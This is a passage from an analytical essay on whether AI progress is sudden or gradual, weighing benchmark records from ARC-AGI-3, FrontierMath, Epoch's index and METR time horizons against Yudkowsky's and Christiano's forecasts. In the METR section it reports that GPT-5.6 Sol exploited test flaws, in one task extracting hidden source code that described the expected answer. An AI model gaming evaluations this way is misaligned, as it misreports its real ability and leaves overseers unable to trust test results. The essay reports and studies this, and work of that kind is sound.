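| Tier 4, revised problems | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol); 90.2% (Claude Fable 5); 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

A *harness* is the software that presents the test to the model and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With reasoning turned off, Astra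 still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

Other companies' results also depended heavily on the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test. If the claim is right, better memory management took an existing model from failing most of the test to nearly completing it. Writers who expect continuous takeoff could call this an engineering fix to an already capable model, but it also fits Yudkowsky's view that a small addition can suddenly make a large ability usable.

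The Tier 4 scores don't form a single series either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If right answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%, and a score of 38% would have meant solving about 61% of the sound problems. The rise from 38% to 83% could therefore be much smaller than it looks. Epoch also gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025, partway through the original series.

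OpenAI's access to the problems is a less likely explanation. OpenAI had seen 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20.

### From near zero to near complete

Scores on a hard test can rise from near 0% to near 100% while ability improves at a constant rate. If the log-odds of solving a problem on a hypothetical test rise by 1.5 every quarter, a score that starts at 1% will reach 4%, 17%, 48%, 80% and 95% over the next five quarters. It gains more than 30 points in both the third and fourth quarters.

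The Standard-harness scores on ARC-AGI-3 look more like a series of steps than a single jump. They rose from 0.43% in May to 7.8%, then 30.2%, then 62.7%. In log-odds, these gains were 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about 7 points was the largest and Astra's gain of more than 32 points was the smallest. The record on the original Tier 4 problems also rose in modest stages, from 5% to 38% in well under a year.

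Broader measures moved far less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch's combined index as 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its own index. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* nevertheless quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "a meaningful step change". He was describing how well it learned unfamiliar games, and an average over many tests could easily hide an improvement in that skill.

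Designers also choose tests that the best current systems fail, so new benchmarks will keep starting near zero. Epoch added Tier 4 because reasoning models had begun to do well on the three easier tiers. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 recalls in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch's website had once suggested some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Within fourteen months of the launch, AI systems had solved all of the revised problems at least once. Scores on the next test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, are again close to zero, with Astra solving 3% of its 68 open mathematical problems.

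The best explanation for the Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 records is therefore fast progress on hard tests, and partly changes in the problems and harnesses. ARC-AGI-1 is stronger evidence of a jump, because language models scored near the bottom of its range for four years while their training compute grew enormously, and their scores rose only when the method changed.

### Christiano's rules after o1

Language modelling was a crowded and very well-funded field by 2024, so o1 is a fair test of Christiano's rules. In 2021, his threshold for a surprise was a gain equivalent to four times the compute. Epoch's central estimate is that reasoning was equivalent to ten times the compute, and Epoch thinks this is plausibly a bigger gain than the transformer brought, at least on these benchmarks. If longer thinking accounts for half of that gain on a log scale, the new training alone was equivalent to about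 three times the compute, just under Christiano's threshold. But the combined gain exceeded the threshold, and it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that such gains would keep shrinking.

The release of o1 also broke the earlier relation between training compute and performance. Epoch thinks that o1 probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, yet its AIME score was eight times as high. Christiano had agreed that a big break in such a relation would count in Yudkowsky's favour. With the new method, scores again rose smoothly with compute, so a developer could extrapolate from o1 to later models more easily than from GPT-4o to o1.

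Other details fit Christiano's view better. The advance came from one of the best-funded laboratories, in its main line of work, and built on published ideas. Rivals had similar models within months, as one would expect in a crowded field.

Yudkowsky and Christiano can each claim o1 as support for their views on scaling. ARC Prize's conclusion that progress now depended on new ideas resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that scaling would need another big insight. But reinforcement learning on chains of thought is a change in the training objective, which Christiano had allowed for. In 2021 they could not agree on what counted as a big insight, and o1 is the kind of case they disagreed about.

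One exception does not refute rules about typical cases, but o1 followed another exception of about the same size, the transformer, and came when the field was far more crowded.

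## Composite indices: a step or a change of slope

o1 looked like a larger advance on some tests than on others. It was about two years ahead of trend on Codeforces, but its early version did no better than an ordinary language model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index that uses nearly 40 benchmarks to give each model a single score, which could reveal changes in the pace of progress. The index resembles the basket of benchmarks Cotra had proposed for a bet, but it tracks scores by date instead of model size.

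### How the index works

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

**Expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

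For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1 at 2.28. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test that fixes the zero point of the scale, and on two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 85.4% | 90.7% |
| Invented, medium | 2 | 4 | 28.5% | 75.4% |
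| Invented, hard | 3.5 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The two models are 0.51 apart in every row, but only the medium benchmark makes o1 look like a breakthrough.

The researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so nothing in the method makes progress look steady. The frontier still rose in nearly a straight line from 2023, by about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

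The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1 unit, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the GPT-3 estimate rests on little data. Many people nevertheless found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies released so many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, how sudden progress feels depends partly on how often companies release models, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that impressions would be a better guide than scores.

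Ho and colleagues tested the suspicion that developers target published benchmarks. They estimated models' capabilities separately using benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported and benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is mild evidence against the suspicion. However, the test compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so it can't show whether scores still reflect models' ability to do useful work.

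### Looking for a change of pace

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit one straight line to the frontier before a breakpoint and another after it, and estimate the date of the break from the data. They count an acceleration if the later line is steeper than the earlier one by a large enough factor, such as two.

In simulated histories where models improve steadily and then suddenly start to improve twice as fast, the change was detectable within two to three months with moderate noise in the scores. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise made the biggest difference, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long.

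In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If 20 of 100 histories contained a real doubling and the method found all of them, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

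All of the simulated accelerations were changes of slope, so they don't show whether the method would recognise a step.

### The acceleration of 2024

On the real scores, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the twofold threshold.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the test on the published index, using scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It puts the break on 8 April 2024, with the index rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the final slopes give an increase of 85%.

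The result rests on only 17 frontier models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of random resamples, depending on the criterion, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve. Gradual acceleration without a break might therefore explain the scores just as well.

Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the break also ends oddly early, on 19 August 2024, before o1-preview came out on 12 September. This may be because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. Joined lines cannot show a jump in September, so a jump would instead appear as a steeper climb that starts too early.

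A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data to September 2026, fits separate lines to the leading reasoning and non-reasoning models and does not require them to meet. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. When o1-preview, the first reasoning model, was released, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before that release. A step in September could therefore look like a change of slope in the spring if the lines were required to meet.

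Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the index. It also found that two independent straight lines performed best across those three.

The size of this step is uncertain. The non-reasoning line includes five models that came out after o1-preview, and Epoch AI's prediction ranges for the next reasoning and non-reasoning models overlapped widely. Some of the acceleration came before reasoning models. The best score rose by less than a point in the year after GPT-4, and then by 3.4 points in under four months, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

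Progress since then has been very regular. Of the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026, the full version of o1, in December 2024, was the furthest ahead of Epoch AI's line, by about six weeks. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 was less than three weeks ahead of the line, although its results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath had looked like sudden breakthroughs. Epoch AI fitted the line to the same 13 models, so their small gaps are partly to be expected, but it did not use Astra in the fit.

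Yudkowsky expected upward breaks, such as a lasting doubling of pace, more often than Christiano did. The steady progress after the doubling fits Christiano's view better, since he expected AI to accelerate without any one system being far ahead of its predecessors.

### How far ahead was o1-preview?

The size of the step at o1-preview depends on which earlier pace one compares it with. In Epoch AI's table, it scored 135.24, which was 5.24 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader since 84 days earlier. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier had risen by about 3.3 points a year:

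**(5.24 − 3.3 × 84 ÷ 365) ÷ 3.3 = 1.4 years ahead of trend**

The table repeats the calculation with other baselines.

| Baseline | Points a year | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 16 months |
| Epoch's line before April 2024 | 8.3 | 5 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3 months |
| Epoch's line after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1 month |

With Epoch AI's newer scores, the longest lead becomes about 20 months and the shortest about 2. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, scored slightly higher, and using its score instead would add one to four months to the lead.

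The pace after April 2024 is the wrong baseline for deciding whether o1-preview broke the trend, because nobody knew that pace in September 2024 and o1 itself contributed to it. The last row does show that o1-preview hardly stands out from the progress that followed.

The slowest baseline exaggerates the lead because it begins at a high point. GPT-4 had just raised the best score by about 7 points in a year, and a pause followed. Under AI Impacts' rule, a return to trend after a pause does not count as a jump. A line that starts at GPT-4's score and rises by 8.3 points a year reaches 138.3 by September 2024, which would put o1-preview about four months behind trend.

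GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The frontier was rising by more than 7 points a year before o1-preview if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of that range, but was not rising if it is at the top.

The pre-April 2024 trend line is the most defensible baseline because it uses several models and ends before o1-preview's release. The model was five months ahead of that line, and the gap between the separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines is nine months. On the index, o1-preview was therefore probably a step of five to nine months, somewhat smaller than the roughly one year implied by its gain in training compute.

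### What a single score can hide

An index can hide a large jump in one ability. If a model moved a full year ahead of trend on 4 of 38 equally weighted benchmarks and stayed on trend on the other 34, its average lead would be just over a month. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models, for example, scored above the formula's predictions on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below them on GeoBench, which tests models on images.

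The S-shaped formula can also smooth out a jump in scores. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark leaps from 2% to 60%. If the benchmark's slope is 4, the leap implies a capability gain of 1.07 units, or about two years of progress, but if the slope is 12, it implies a gain of only 0.36, or about eight months. The fit estimates the slope from the same scores, and a new benchmark with few results may provide little basis for distinguishing between the two. This smoothing is often right, since percentage scores exaggerate gains in the middle of their range, but it could also hide a real jump in capability.

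The scale has no natural unit. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by the same number, and dividing the slopes by it, leaves every predicted score unchanged. This does not affect the measure of years ahead of trend, because the gain and the yearly rate change by the same factor. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would change that measure. *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index therefore does not prove that ability itself grew at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well.

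The benchmarks behind the index keep changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly added benchmarks would count toward it. Each recalculation can also change the scores of old models. Between the two Epoch tables used here, o4-mini rose from 144.92 to 146.40, equal to more than five weeks of progress at the recent pace. However, dropping benchmarks at random made little difference to the overall rate. In 100 trials by Ho and colleagues, 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

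Epoch ran only five of the original benchmarks itself and took the other results from outside sources, which often tested models in different ways. The wider record used for forecasting is even less independent. Costa's audit, which runs to August 2026, covers 62 AI systems and 71 quantitative results. METR's measurements of task length supplied 52 of those results, or 73%. These figures describe the audit's sample, not Epoch's index. Because the 52 results share one group's tasks and methods, a flaw in the method could affect all of them, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

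Costa also found that public data can hardly test Christiano's prediction about model size and performance. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR result. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies need a baseline too, because some of their safety policies apply stricter measures if AI speeds up its own development. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the three main ones:

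- **Anthropic** looks for twice the progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.
- **OpenAI** looks for a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- **Google DeepMind** looks for a model whose use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and gives no number.

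Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. They show that three months at that rate adds as much extra progress as a year at twice the trend rate. Both add one year's worth of normal progress, since the fivefold rate adds four times the normal progress for a quarter of a year (4 × ¼ = 1).

The equivalence assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024, the longer baseline that Anthropic used. If the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, the two baselines differ considerably, and 2024 includes months at both the slower and the faster rate.

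This effect is large enough to change whether a model crosses the threshold set by Anterola and colleagues, which is five times the trend rate. They tested Claude Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos scored about 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 some 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the 16.4 points a year by which Anthropic's models improved from February 2024 to February 2025, so the rate for Mythos was 2.66 times the trend, well below the threshold. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement after April 2024 was 1.95 times the rate before it. If the baseline had been slower by that ratio, the result would have been 5.2, and Mythos would have crossed the threshold.

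Anterola and colleagues argue that the baseline period must stay fixed. Suppose progress becomes 50% faster every year. A company that always compares it with the previous year will get a ratio of 1.5 each time and never find a doubling, even though after four years progress is five times as fast as at the start. With a fixed baseline, the company would detect the doubling, but because progress sped up gradually, the doubling would not be evidence of a sudden jump.

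Globaia reports that METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, using a benchmark trend based on Anthropic's version of the index. METR also concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

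## Agent benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI ability in human working time, whereas Epoch's index has no natural unit. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR tests models as *agents*, which run code and use other tools over many steps before submitting a result.

### How METR measures a time horizon

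*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

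The measurement has four steps:

1. **Time people.** METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For tasks without a successful human attempt, researchers estimated the time.
2. **Run the model.** It attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
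4. **Read off the horizon.** This is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one in Epoch's index:

**Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

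| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour. The model's chance of success on a particular one-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

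### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again (METR, 2026). The table gives some of the results, with error intervals in brackets. The last column compares each model with the one above it, assuming that horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | Days ahead of trend |
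|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | – |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −230 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | +55 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | +80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | −35 |

The largest lead belongs to o3. Its horizon was just over twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain that should have taken about 133 days. It came out 51 days later:

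**log₂(121 ÷ 60) × 131 − 51 = 82 days ahead of trend**

The two error intervals overlap, so the true lead could be smaller or larger. But the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty, because both models were tested on the same tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI, both horizons would be too high, but the ratio between them would change less. Kwa and colleagues also found that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. The step was probably real, but it was under three months, much smaller than o3's lead of nearly five years on Codeforces.

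A larger change came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, only half a doubling above that of GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. Over the next nine and a half months the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 60, doubling every 80 days. o1 was released during that period. Two measurements can't show whether the horizon jumped or grew steadily at a faster rate, but they are consistent with the general acceleration since 2024.

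### Which doubling time to use

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. Later estimates depend on the starting year and the set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

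The first figure for the new tasks still uses old results for models before GPT-4. METR changed the tasks far more than the models between the two columns. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by 35% on the new tasks and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

These differences can shift a forecast by more than a year. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. AI would reach that length in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. All three rates describe steady exponential growth, so none implies a jump.

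### Why the measurement fails at long horizons

METR's results became less reliable as models became able to do more of the longest tasks in its suite. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The critique *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the range that matters most for the models it discusses. One or two extra successes in that range can significantly raise a model's measured time horizon.

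On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon was overstated. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equal to about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

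Other choices, such as which tasks to include, affect the estimates more. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. Without the 34 tasks that METR had made public, the figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

Whether Opus 4.6 looks like a step depends on those 34 tasks. It came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. On the full suite, it was 80 to 120 days ahead of a 131-day trend, depending on how much the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon. It was roughly on trend on the private tasks.

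The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for doing better. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its measured horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon is not an independent check, because it comes from the same curve. METR (2026) notes that better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

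METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is about four months of progress. METR also needs a model to fail enough tasks to find its 50% point, and the strongest models fail too few. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

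The next month, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cheating.

The suite can therefore show that no large jump occurred at horizons of up to several hours, but it would detect one poorly beyond that, because a model that could do a week's work and one that could do a year's work would both pass nearly every task.

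### SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures how well agents fix real problems in open-source software, using automatic tests to check the repairs. The best score was about 2% in 2023. On SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of the problems, the best score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025. Some of the rise from 2% came from switching to the filtered set.

Kwa and colleagues converted the SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons and got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found on their own tasks with models from 2024. The difference may come from the benchmark's estimates of how long humans take, which are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the benchmark's estimates are especially low for the easier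 problems, early models' horizons will look too short and later growth too fast.

The slow rise in 2025 is also weak evidence of a plateau. OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after finding flaws in the tests, including some that rejected correct repairs. As with the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, such flaws lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach and make progress near the top look slow.

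Newer coding tests leave more room for scores to rise, but they have no long record of past scores for comparison. A September 2026 comparison in Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists top scores of 54.4% on FrontierCode, 59.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE.

### Two S-curves instead of one exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow.

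An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. If growth was steepest around then, the ceiling would be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on those tasks before the paper came out, though the lower end of its error interval was 110 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 7 to 12 hours makes such a low ceiling very hard to defend.

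The S-curve fitted well partly because Ge and colleagues measured its errors in minutes instead of proportions. Predicting double GPT-4's actual 5.4 minutes would count about as much against a curve as a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models.

Their main proposal is more interesting. It separates what a model can do without reasoning from what reasoning adds:

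**Horizon = base ability × (1 + gain from reasoning)**

Each part follows its own S-curve, up to scaling constants. In the fitted model, base ability improved fastest in November 2024, and the gain from reasoning was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. Overall growth looked exponential because gains from reasoning sped up as base ability levelled off. Without another breakthrough, overall growth would slow.

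Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that the exponential forecast is fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's straight line, so a closer fit is only weak evidence for it. METR objects to S-curves in general, saying that there is no sign of a slowdown yet and that small changes in early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. The predicted slowdown also begins at about the point where METR's suite stops giving reliable values.

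Under this model, the record could be smooth even if AI needs more big insights, as Yudkowsky believes. Several breakthroughs, each starting as the last one fades, can add up to a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line would then continue only if the next breakthrough arrived on time, and an unusually large one could make it jump upward.

### Sudden waves or a rising tide

METR's tasks come mainly from software, where a computer can check the answer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of work. They gave 41 language models tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and asked workers with experience of each job to rate the results from 1 to 9. A result counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager could use it without edits.

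The March 2026 version of the study covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, and the July version more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations. In both, Mertens and colleagues found a "rising tide" of gradual improvement on short and long tasks alike, and little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI goes from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding over a short period. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

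The July data differ from METR's mainly in how much success rates fall as tasks get longer. In the July data, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On the METR curve in the earlier example, its success rate would fall to 17%.

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as gradual, yet they estimate that task length doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's rate. These findings are compatible because success in their data hardly depends on task length, so a small improvement is enough to double the horizon. Around a 60% success rate, a doubling corresponds to only about two percentage points on their curve, compared with about 14 on METR's, so the two doubling times are not comparable.

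METR's steeper curve also implies gradual improvement rather than a sudden wave. For success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%, models' horizons have to grow 25-fold. That takes about 20 months if horizons double every 131 days, or 14 months if they double every 89. Both periods are closer to the years Christiano expected than to a jump within weeks.

However, the workplace study has weaknesses as a test of takeoff. The models only had to produce written answers, not carry out long projects. GPT-4 helped select the tasks by judging where a language model could save time. The workers estimated how long the tasks took, and random errors in those estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. An average over thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly while individual tasks go abruptly from failure to success, much as GPT-5 was consistent on most of METR's two-hour tasks.

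### Work that is harder to check

METR's tasks are also less messy than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate, which suggests that messiness delays progress without changing the trend.

Later evidence is less favourable to that view. Naam's November 2026 article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Part of the difference could come from changes in what employees ask the AI to do, since they choose the tasks and there is no fixed test.

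METR added longer and more open-ended tasks the same month, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

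Scores on realistic work in other fields are low too. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent completed 12% of the tasks in GDPx, a November 2026 test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The test covers 11 fields, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores.

The gap matters more to the takeoff dispute than the low scores do, because a smooth trend on checkable software tasks is weak evidence of how a lagging ability will catch up.

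### The 2021 forecast on coding assistants

In his September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano forecast revenue for Codex, a product that later became a large business. OpenAI had recently released Codex as a model that wrote code from a description, and later reused the name for a coding agent. Christiano thought Codex was not useful yet. He guessed its annual revenue would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million and then double every year.

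Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He suggested a bet in which Christiano took his own predicted path and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be over or under some figure, because big jumps in value would surprise him.

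Even if revenue had started at the full $10 million at the end of 2021, doubling every year would have brought it to only $160 million by the end of 2025 and $320 million by the end of 2026. Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release. The company said the figure had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced annualised revenue of $500 million in June 2025 and more than $1 billion that November.

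Claude Code alone was therefore well ahead of the forecast for the whole technology:

**log₂(1,000 ÷ 160) = 2.6 years ahead of Christiano's forecast**

Yudkowsky would have won the bet he suggested, and probably an over-under bet too. But the forecast could have been wrong only about the speed of growth, because revenue that grew 3.2-fold every year would also have gone from $10 million to $1 billion in four years without any jump.

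The actual path was less even than that. Cursor's revenue doubled in about five months, and Claude Code's grew two and a half times in about three. Claude Code's rise from nothing to $1 billion exaggerates the change, because programmers were already paying for other coding tools. Annualised revenue also projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, which makes fast growth look larger than actual yearly sales would. Even so, growth this fast in an established market counts somewhat against Christiano, who had expected "a nice experience curve".

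Yudkowsky gets only modest credit, because he hadn't ruled out either stagnation or a leap. But he said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex, which was a good choice. Christiano was right that coding assistants would be weak at first and become very valuable well before any takeoff.

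## How quickly models crossed the human expert range

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's September 2021 chat, Christiano also predicted that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky did not commit to the opposite forecast, so the evidence mainly tests Christiano's prediction.

The test needs human scores on the same benchmark as the AI scores. The *human expert range* runs from a competent non-specialist to the best human specialists, with the specialists' average in between. The crossing time to the average is:

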